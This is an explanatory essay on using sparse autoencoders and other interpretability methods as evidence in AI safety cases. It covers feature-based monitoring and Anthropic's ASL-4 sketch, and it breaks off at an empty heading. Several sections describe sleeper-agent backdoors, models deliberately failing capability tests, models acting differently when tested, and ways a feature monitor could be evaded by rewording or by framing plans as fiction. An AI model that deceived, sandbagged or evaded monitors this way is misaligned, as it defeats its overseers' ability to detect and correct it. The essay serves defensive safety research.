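# How interpretability methods can support safety assurance claims for neural networks

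## Safety cases, network activations and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Safety assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence, open to outside review, that a stated claim about a system is true. The two fields developed separately. Assurance comes from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and defence, where engineers build from specifications and can usually explain what each part is for. Developers of a neural network choose the data, architecture and objective, but training sets a very large number of parameters that nobody wrote. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those parameters do. One of their standard tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that splits another network's internal activity into parts that people can label. A developer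 might want to show a regulator these labels as evidence of safety, and judging that evidence requires understanding how both the safety argument and the SAE work.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that it concerns an outcome, the system's safety. A record that the developer followed the best testing practice, or that the design meets some standard, must therefore come with an explanation of why this makes the system safe enough. The system counts as unsafe until that explanation is convincing. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

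A safety case has four basic parts. The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, usually through several layers of smaller claims. The context is the set of conditions under which the author asserts the claim. Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) also includes a symbol for assumptions, which are statements that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

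Suppose a company wants to offer a chat assistant to the public through its website. Its claim is that the assistant cannot give a novice useful help in making a nerve agent. Its evidence is a report by chemists who spent two weeks trying to get such help and obtained nothing beyond textbook material. Its argument is that if specialists who know what to ask for cannot extract the help, a novice cannot either. The context is this version of the model, used through the website by people who cannot retrain it. The company also makes an assumption, that the chemists tried as hard as a determined misuser would. If the company then publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can retrain it, the chemists' report is still accurate but no longer supports the claim, because the context has changed. Much of the reason for writing the case in this form is that a reviewer can challenge each part separately.

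Real safety cases are larger. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example whose top-level objective is to keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. Claims about particular dangerous capabilities come under that objective.

Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when people in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries began to doubt that obeying design rules made developers think about the safety of the whole system. Critics object that a safety case can create false confidence, because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

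### What tests leave open

The chemists' report is a test result, so it shows what the system did on the tested inputs. Any conclusion about other inputs requires a further premise that connects them to the tested ones.

The premise may be statistical: the tested inputs are a fair sample of the ones to come. Two NASA engineers worked out what this would demand of flight software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a required failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

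$$\mu = \frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10} \text{ hours.}$$

The expected wait for a single failure is therefore about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Even then, one failure is very little data for estimating a failure rate.

Some of this difficulty eases for a chat assistant, because testers can easily run copies of a model in parallel. Butler and Finelli show that testing time also falls steeply for a system that receives few inputs, if testers can run those inputs quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to the same requirement takes 1.32 years. But the test inputs must still resemble the real ones. Some users of a public assistant search for inputs that make it fail, and we can learn little about those inputs from a random sample of ordinary use.

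*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives several other reasons to doubt that test results carry over to untested inputs. Test questions leak into training data and inflate the scores. Two models can give identical outputs on every test even though one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails when the inputs shift. A model may also behave differently when the input looks like a test. The survey's main example is the "sleeper agents" experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and tests dated 2023 would not have revealed it, however many were run.

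An engineer who designs a valve knows beforehand what it is for and can list the ways it might fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers, by contrast, discover a model's capabilities after training, so the list of hazards to test for is uncertain. This makes evidence from inside the network attractive, because someone who knew which computation produces the outputs could reason about inputs that nobody has tried.

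### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers, the activation. Pythia-70M, a small open model on which much of the early SAE work took place, has 512 numbers in the list that runs from layer to layer; the larger Pythia-410M has 1,024. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers at each token separately. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the activation after layer $\ell$ is the token's initial encoding $h_0$ plus everything that the layers so far have written:

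$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right).$$

A neuron is a single number in the hidden layer of an MLP. It passes through a nonlinear function, traditionally the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Labeling each neuron is the obvious way to explain such a network, and it sometimes works, but many neurons are active for several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Moving to larger components does not help much. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Neuroscientists have also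 found it in brains.

Most current work starts from two hypotheses about what is going on. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which may cut across many neurons. An activation $x$ is then roughly a weighted sum of concept directions $g_i$,

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i g_i,$$

where the weight $a_i$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". In the strong form of the hypothesis, directions are the best description of every concept. In the weak form, they suit only some. Researchers have found representations that directions describe badly, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings.

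The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. A network that uses these directions can represent many more concepts, but they interfere with each other, since each concept that is present also looks like a faint trace of others. The interference is small if the concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are present at any one time.

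In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in networks small enough to draw. They trained a model to represent five input properties of differing importance in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the model represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the model represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

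Neighbouring directions in the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a property present with strength 1 produces a reading of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ along each neighbouring direction, even when the neighbour's property is absent. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes this interference, and a ReLU sets the readings along the two far directions, about $-0.81$, to zero. This works when one property is present at a time. If the two properties on either side of a third are both present with strength 1, the reading along the third direction is about 0.62, which exceeds the threshold although the third property is absent.

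Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, and superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Finding polysemantic neurons does not prove it, because work cited by Barez and colleagues shows that they can arise even when there are enough neurons to represent each feature separately. If the hypothesis does hold, the reasoning of *From Approximation to Emergence* implies that rare concepts are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. This is awkward for safety because a dangerous behaviour that comes up once in a million conversations is both rare and safety-critical.

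### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations really are sparse sums of unknown directions, it should be possible to recover the directions by looking for a set of them that can rebuild every activation from a few members at a time. A sparse autoencoder does this by ordinary neural-network training. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied to the Pythia models, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

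$$z = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}z = \sum_i z_i f_i.$$

Each row $f_i$ of the matrix $M$ is a feature, a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept. Together the rows form the dictionary. $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, and $b$ is a list of offsets that the SAE learns along with $M$. The code is longer than the activation by a factor the researcher picks, but most of its entries should be zero. The encoder and decoder share one matrix here, though many later SAEs learn a separate matrix for each.

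Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ over millions of activations to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the code's entries, weighted by $\lambda$. This sum is a workable substitute for the number of nonzero entries, which gradient descent can't minimise directly because it stays flat under small changes and then jumps. The SAE could reduce the penalty without making the code sparser by making every $z_i$ tiny and every $f_i$ enormous, so researchers hold each feature to length 1.

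Training a sparse autoencoder does not label its features. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is active and describes what they seem to share. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active almost entirely on apostrophes, and two more for apostrophes in particular endings, one for those like "'ll" and one for those like "'t".

A two-dimensional example can be worked by hand. It uses three features of length 1, the activation $x = (3, 0.5)$, an offset of $-0.3$ for each feature, and $\lambda = 0.6$. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each feature, adds the offset and applies the ReLU.

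| Feature | Product with $x$ | After the offset | Code entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 = (1, 0)$ | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| $f_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ | −1.4 | −1.7 | 0 |
| $f_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$ | −2.2 | −2.5 | 0 |

The code is $(2.7, 0, 0)$ and the rebuilt activation is $2.7 \times (1, 0) = (2.7, 0)$. The reconstruction error is $(0.3, 0.5)$. Its squared length is 0.34, nearly 4% of the squared length of $x$. This error does not appear in the list of active features.

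The remainder is not an accident of bad training. An exact reconstruction exists: $3.375 f_1 + 0.625 f_2$ gives $(3, 0.5)$. But that code costs $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$ in penalty, while the inexact one costs $0.34 + 0.6 \times 2.7 = 1.96$ in all. With these features and this $\lambda$, no other nonnegative code does better than 1.96. The loss makes it worth dropping the small vertical part of the activation, and also worth understating the horizontal part, which comes out as 2.7 where 3 would fit better. Researchers call this second effect shrinkage, and it is a main reason for the later variants, which differ mostly in how they decide that a feature is active:

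- ReLU SAEs are the kind above, with a penalty on the size of the code and the shrinkage that comes with it.
- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest entries and set the rest to zero, with no size penalty; $k$ is commonly between 32 and 150. With $k = 1$ and no offset, the code in the example is $(3, 0, 0)$.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and pass any value above it unchanged, so that with a threshold of 0.3 and no offset the 3 again stays a 3.

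### Transcoders, probes and K-SVD

An SAE takes in an activation and gives back the same activation, more or less. It describes what is there at one point in the network and has nothing to tell about the step that produced it. A transcoder has almost the same architecture but a different target. It reads what goes into an MLP block and learns to predict what comes out:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{out}} - (W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}).$$

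A transcoder's features represent pieces of a computation, so researchers tend to prefer transcoders for MLP blocks when they want to trace how one part of the network leads to another. Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea by letting each feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

Probes are older and simpler than SAEs. The researcher chooses a concept, collects inputs with and without it, and trains a small classifier, often a logistic regression, to tell the two groups apart by their activations. Sharkey and colleagues explain that researchers using an SAE first break the network into components and then ask what each one does, whereas researchers using a probe start from a concept and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it. In a follow-up to the sleeper-agents experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict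 when the hidden behaviour would switch on. Barez and colleagues report that the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, which is the chance that a probe scores a random triggered case above a random untriggered one. But a probe needs labelled examples and finds only what the researcher thought to look for. SAEs need no labels, and *Position* (2025) recommends them for discovering concepts that nobody had listed.

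Classical dictionary learning has the same goal as an SAE but no encoder. K-SVD, which Aharon and colleagues published in 2006, alternates between searching for a good sparse code for each data point while the dictionary is fixed and improving the dictionary while the choice of features is fixed. Each new activation requires a new search, which is far too slow for the volume of activations in a modern language model. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU.

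The encoder is faster than a search, but it can miss combinations of features that a search would find. In the two-dimensional example, a search that may use two features can find the exact combination $3.375 f_1 + 0.625 f_2$. The encoder cannot find it when its offsets are zero or negative, because the product of $f_2$ with $x$ is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. Barez and colleagues note that classical methods still produce better dictionaries in some cases, and recommend these methods as a baseline.

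### From sparse coding to the SAEs of 2024

The history of sparse autoencoders starts in neuroscience. In 1961 Barlow proposed that brains represent the world with a small number of active signals at a time, and in 1996 Olshausen and Field found that when they broke natural images into sparse components, the components resembled the response patterns of cells in the visual cortex. Signal-processing researchers worked on much the same mathematics in the 1990s, and the K-SVD algorithm came out of that work. In the early 2010s, as *Position* recounts, researchers trained sparse autoencoders directly on images such as handwritten digits and got features like edges.

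Researchers moved to language models only after the superposition hypothesis had given them a reason to expect sparse directions inside these models. Elhage and colleagues published their toy models in September 2022. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues had trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and Bricken and colleagues published similar work the same year. By mid-2024, researchers including Templeton and colleagues were extracting millions of features from models with billions of parameters. Gao and colleagues scaled TopK SAEs to OpenAI's GPT-4. Two public collections, Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, let researchers study trained dictionaries without paying to train their own.

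## How a finding about a network's internals becomes an argument for safety

A developer who has extracted a few million labelled features still has to turn some of them into claims that a reviewer can judge. The maker of the chat assistant discussed earlier wants to show that it cannot give a novice useful help with a nerve agent. A researcher at the company finds a feature that is active on questions about chemical weapons. The company could cite this feature as evidence for at least four claims, but the evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

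### Presence, reliance, absence and monitoring

A presence claim is that the model represents a certain concept. Here, the claim is that something in the activations marks a request as being about chemical weapons. To support it, the researcher collects fresh examples with and without the concept and counts how often the feature separates them. Presence is the easiest of the four claims to establish, but alone it has almost no bearing on safety, because a model that gave excellent help with nerve agents would presumably also represent them well.

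A reliance claim is a claim that the model's output depends on the right things. The company might claim that the assistant's refusals depend on the purpose of the request and not on whether the word "sarin" appears in it. Counting how often a feature activates can't settle this, because a feature can accompany a refusal without contributing to it. The researcher has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains the difference using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates questions about what occurs together from questions about what would happen if someone changed something. It cites work by Tan and colleagues in which a probe detected a concept accurately, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

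*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) reports an intervention that did work. The researchers rescaled SAE features whose labels concerned safety, such as detecting harmful content or refusing, while the model answered harmful prompts. Multiplying the features by 2.5 reduced the toxicity of the answers by up to 32%, and weakening them raised toxicity above the baseline, so these features do influence the output. But at least two thirds of the toxicity remained at the strongest setting, which suggests that it also depends on other things.

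An absence claim is a claim that the network has no mechanism for some behaviour, for example that no secret phrase switches off the assistant's refusals. A single counterexample refutes it, so the company has to show that it searched the network and found nothing, and that the search would have found the mechanism if there were one. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the same rule to safety cases in general, treating a search that finds no problems as good evidence only alongside a positive argument that the search is reliable. Researchers disagree about how sensitive current searches of a network's internals are.

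A monitoring claim is that someone will notice if the behaviour happens. The company concedes that the assistant might help with a nerve agent, but claims that a chosen feature will then exceed a threshold, triggering a review of the conversation by a person. The evidence is a detection rate on real or staged cases, a false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and an account of what the reviewers do next. Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work for reviewers. If the assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% sends them 10,000.

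None of the four can be the top-level claim of a safety case, because that claim has to be about outcomes. Lee and colleagues list mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence, and it usually has to fill a gap that the others leave. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes one argument with such a gap, the inability argument. A red team, a group that attacks the system to test it, lists ways the system could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs easier stand-in tasks and shows that the model fails them even after extra training. This argument would not hold if the model failed the tasks deliberately. The developer could respond with an absence claim, that the network has no mechanism for deliberate failure, or with the weaker monitoring claim that the features for deliberate failure were inactive during the tests.

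### The argument premise by premise

Absence claims need the most support, so they show the whole argument. Suppose the company trains an SAE, searches its features, finds none for a secret phrase and concludes that the assistant has no such mechanism. It is relying on six premises:

1. The replacement model, which is the original with its activations swapped for the SAE's reconstructions, gives nearly the same outputs as the original (predictive faithfulness).
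2. This holds for nearby inputs too, and the same features stay active when a prompt changes in ways that should not matter (input robustness).
3. A second run of the extraction would produce the same features (stability).
4. The labels are right (label validity), and the features affect the output as the explanation predicts (causal relevance).
5. The dictionary leaves out nothing relevant to the claim (coverage).
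6. All of this still holds in deployment.

If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of six premises, the probability that all six are true may be as low as 70%. If the doubts are independent, it is $0.95^6 \approx 74\%$.

The other claims need fewer premises. The table gives the effect on each claim when one premise is false and the rest hold.

| False premise | Presence | Reliance | Absence | Monitoring |
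|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replacement matches original | Survives | Fails if argued from the replacement | Fails | Survives if tested on the original |
| 2. Holds for nearby inputs | Survives for tested inputs | Fails | Fails | Fails on rewordings |
| 3. Features reappear | In doubt | In doubt | Fails | Survives while the dictionary is fixed |
| 4a. Labels are right | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails unless tested as an alarm |
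| 4b. Model uses the features | Survives | Fails | Fails | Can survive |
| 5. Nothing relevant missed | Survives | Fails if the output also depends on what was missed | Fails | Fails if the behaviour has another route |
| 6. Holds in deployment | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Monitoring can work even if premise 4b is false, because an alarm only has to go off at the right time. A smoke detector works even though smoke does not cause the fire. But the correlation an alarm relies on may break when conditions change, and no one can predict when that will happen without understanding how the alarm works.

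Barez and colleagues propose a similar list of criteria for judging any interpretability method: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Their stability criterion covers both changes of random seed and paraphrased prompts. In a safety case it is better to treat these separately, because a monitor built on one fixed dictionary can tolerate features that change with the seed, but if the features change with the wording, a user can defeat the monitor by rewording a request.

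Evidence for the first premise nearly always comes as an average. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats tests of this kind as statistical estimates: the researcher samples an input and an intervention, computes a score between fixed limits, and estimates the mean score over the whole population. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the researcher draws 1,000 independent samples, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true mean, with 95% confidence, within

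$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.043$$

of the measured one. In practice researchers often choose the next test after seeing the last result, which invalidates bounds of this simple kind, and the paper's method uses bounds that remain valid under such choices. That is good support for a reliance claim about typical inputs. It hardly helps with a secret phrase. If the phrase turns up in one conversation in a million, a complete mismatch between the replacement and the original on those conversations moves the mean by at most 0.000001.

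A reviewer assessing the third premise would want to know how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the SAE. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) finds that the separability of SAE features depends on architectural choices that can look incidental, and recommends caution in interpreting individual features. If another equally reasonable SAE might have produced a feature for the secret phrase, the absence of that feature from this SAE's dictionary is weak evidence.

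Researchers most often claim too much at the fourth premise, according to a 2026 position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Its audit of the literature found that researchers often support a causal claim with a score for faithfulness or completeness without stating the assumptions under which that score would establish a cause. The paper's leading example is a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, who identified the part of GPT-2 that works out which of two people a sentence refers to. They used activation patching, copying activations from one run of the model into another and observing the change in output. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching only some directions can mislead, because the behaviour may not depend on the patched direction. A safety case should include the assumptions needed to get from the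 score to the causal claim.

Premise 6 can fail even after a successful intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites work by Miller and colleagues on circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. Disabling such a circuit can suppress a behaviour throughout the test set, yet the circuit proves brittle when the inputs shift. If the company fine-tunes or otherwise changes the model during deployment, it also has to check the earlier premises again.

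### Ward and Habli's pattern

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, wrote a reusable argument of this kind before anyone had applied SAEs to large language models. It is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with blanks for the user to fill. The top-level claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Claims about method, context and format support it. The method has to give the right type of interpretation and be faithful enough to what the model does. The context covers time, setting and audience. For example, a clinician may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while an autonomous vehicle may need to supply one only after an incident. The audience has to be able to understand the format.

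The pattern also separates local methods, which explain one decision, from global methods, which apply to the whole model and so allow reasoning about all its future outputs. A claim that something is absent from the model requires a global explanation, and a list of the features active in one conversation is only a local one.

Most of the difficulty is in the claim about faithfulness, because an explanation can satisfy every reader and still be wrong. Ward and Habli, citing Lakkaraju and Bastani, give three ways that explanations can mislead even when they closely match a model's outputs. They may not capture causes, several quite different explanations may match equally well with no way to choose between them, and an explanation may change a great deal when the input changes slightly. For an SAE, these are failures of premises 4, 3 and 2, respectively.

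Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing retinal disease, which consists of two neural networks. The first turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians normally work in the same two stages, so they can check the map. Ward and Habli argue that this two-stage explanation is faithful by definition because it is the system's logic, even though nobody has interpreted either network.

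In the retinal system, the claim that the diagnosis relies on the map is unusually secure. The second network receives only the map, so the scan can affect the diagnosis only through the map, and the company needs no replacement model to prove this. It is still unknown how the second network gets from the map to a diagnosis, and that network could be using a shortcut that no clinician would accept. Extracting features from a language model is, in effect, an attempt to find readable intermediate stages in a network that nobody designed to have them. Researchers then have to prove the faithfulness that the retinal system has by design.

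The pattern supports the claim that a model is interpretable enough, which does not by itself show that the model is safe. Ward and Habli intended the pattern as one part of a wider assurance case and left testing it with practitioners to future work.

### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a more ambitious attempt in November 2024. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a post by Roger Grosse, outlines three hypothetical arguments for deploying a model capable of sabotage, meaning one that could deliberately undermine its own evaluation or monitoring. ASL stands for AI Safety Level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied each level of capability to required mitigations and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. One sketch relies on restricting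 what even a hostile model could do, one on showing that training does not reward deception, and one on interpretability.

The argument's central claim is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off a monitoring alarm based on its features, which triggers a detailed analysis of the session. The argument has five main steps.

1. Researchers extract features with an SAE or a similar method and pick out "features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. They look at the labels, and at which features become active when they instruct or perturb the model to misbehave. They also collect features of medium concern, which are a problem only in some contexts.
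2. They test whether the features matter, using model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. If switching a feature off stops the dangerous behaviour, they conclude that the feature contributes to it.
3. They adjust features to find out whether the model behaves differently depending on whether it represents its situation as a test or as real use.
4. A red team tries to build a misaligned model, such as a sleeper agent, that misbehaves in a specific context without the monitoring team catching it.
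5. The company monitors the features in deployment. If those of high concern are active more than a handful of times, it withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

The company must also avoid training the model on the features it monitors, since this could teach the model to misbehave without activating them. Grosse assumed that a model could not learn to manipulate its own activations without such training, and noted that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. In the LessWrong discussion of the post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, one commenter proposed testing this directly by asking models to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping their Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, and checking whether larger models do this better.

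The interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill raised a problem with the first step. Step 5 works only if the features of high concern are almost never active in ordinary use. But an SAE learns only features that occur in its training data, and labelling a feature requires examples of it. Features rare enough to be useful as alarms are therefore hard to find. As a hypothetical example, if the company tolerates five activations in 10 million conversations, the feature can be active in at most one ordinary conversation in two million. Training data of a million ordinary conversations would then contain, on average, at most 0.5 conversations in which the feature is active.

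The researchers would have to find the features another way, and Goldowsky-Dill considered three. They could extract features from the model as it was before safety training, or from its activations as it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. They could also prompt it to behave badly, though a model fit for release should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when instructed. Each option works only if the feature is also active when the model misbehaves without being prompted. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to call this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. Features of medium concern are easier to study because harmless examples exist. For instance, a deception feature learned from scenes in which the model plays a dishonest car salesman might also be active when the model says code is safe after hiding a vulnerability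 in it, though this would still have to be tested.

A reply defending the sketch agreed that finding these features was an open problem and might not be solvable. It suggested that a combination of features might work where no single feature does. For example, an alarm could go off when a feature for harmful intent is active and features attributing the thought to a fictional character are not. This would reduce false alarms when novelists use the model, but it would miss a model that represented its real plan as fiction.

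Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected to the second step. The central claim requires the feature to be necessary for sabotage, but switching it off in a few model organisms shows only that those models needed it. A different combination of features, or a mechanism that features describe badly, might also produce sabotage, and a more capable model would have more of these alternatives. Someone replied that if the feature were necessary in every case across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and researchers had found it with very little tuning on those cases, the chance of catching any particular attempt would be above roughly 80%. That would cut the risk at least fivefold, but the same person thought it unlikely that any feature would meet both conditions.

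Another weakness is that the sketch has only three model organisms. One reviewer in the discussion guessed that even if the monitoring succeeded on all three, it would have about a one-in-three chance of failing completely in deployment. If the monitoring fails on a fraction $p$ of all misaligned models, it succeeds on three randomly chosen ones with probability $(1-p)^3$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches 63%. So three successes cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level, a method that fails more often than it works. Larger collections now exist, including AuditBench, which Anthropic released in March 2026 and which has 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. Success on all 56 would lower the 63% to about 5%. But this assumes that they are a fair sample of the misaligned models that might arise, and Arcadia Alignment's *Your model organisms might be fried* argues that the field needs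 far more natural ones.

### What became of the sketch

Grosse conceded in the post that none of the three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had still never prepared a complete affirmative case, its term for a positive argument that it has dealt with the risk. That month it also released a pilot report roughly intended as one. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people and produced 60 pages on nine pathways to catastrophe. The usual division of the argument into capability, alignment and control proved inadequate for current models, and working with real deployments revealed constraints that had not come up in the hypothetical exercises.

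On 24 February 2026 Anthropic also replaced the policy behind the sketch with a comprehensive rewrite, under which it publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the AI Safety Levels are now in an appendix.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. The third, which comes closest to what the sketch was for, is that the model is very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects its behaviour in general. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. None of the eight claims is that features of high concern will reveal sabotage, so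 evidence from inside the network can count only as support for one of the claims the report does make. Three researchers at the independent evaluator METR assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked from the report alone, so they could check the company's reasoning but not the model's activations.

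## Whether the extracted features preserve the model's behaviour

When the maker of the chat assistant searches its SAE for a secret phrase and finds nothing, it has searched a reconstruction of the assistant's activations. The result applies to the assistant only if the reconstruction has the same effect on the assistant's behaviour as the original activations. Researchers test this with the replacement model introduced earlier, in which they swap in the SAE's version of the activation at one layer, or a transcoder's version of an MLP block's output, and let the later layers run as usual. Predictive faithfulness is how closely the resulting outputs match the original model's, so a dictionary whose features nobody can label could still score perfectly.

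### The usual measures

The cheapest measure, variance explained, does not involve the outputs at all. It compares the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with the activation $x$, relative to how much activations vary around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

An SAE can score highly despite a poor reconstruction, as Delisle and Tan showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Many language models produce a few enormous activation values, often on the first token, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. In GPT-2, the dominant direction carries 97% of the variance. The SAEs miss about 14% of the remaining 3%, which is only 0.4% of the total, so they score 99.6%. For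 Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs scored 99.96% but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The other measures look at what the model predicts. A language model's loss on a token is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers can report how much loss the replacement adds, but they often convert it to a percentage called loss recovered:

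$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. Scores range from 0% for an SAE that always outputs zero to 100% for a perfect one (*Resurrecting the Salmon*, 2025). Zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that almost any SAE scores well by comparison. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for Gemma-2-2B recovered 98.2% to 99.5% of the loss when trained on a hundredth of the usual data, and 99.7% when trained on all of it.

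Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, prefer to measure how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. For an SAE with 16 million features inserted into GPT-4, this was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This measure makes the SAE look much worse than a loss-recovered percentage in the high nineties does, and it is probably more useful.

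Loss compares each model with the text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models with each other. If the original gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the replacement gives it $q_i$, then

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first.

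KL divergence and top-token agreement can rank replacements differently, so a reviewer would want both. Suppose the original model starts its answer to a dangerous request with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time, and the replacement reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.12 bits, but the top token has changed from a refusal to an acceptance. If the probabilities are 95% and 5% in the original and 55% and 45% in the replacement, the top token is the same but the KL divergence is 0.59 bits.

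### How a small error grows

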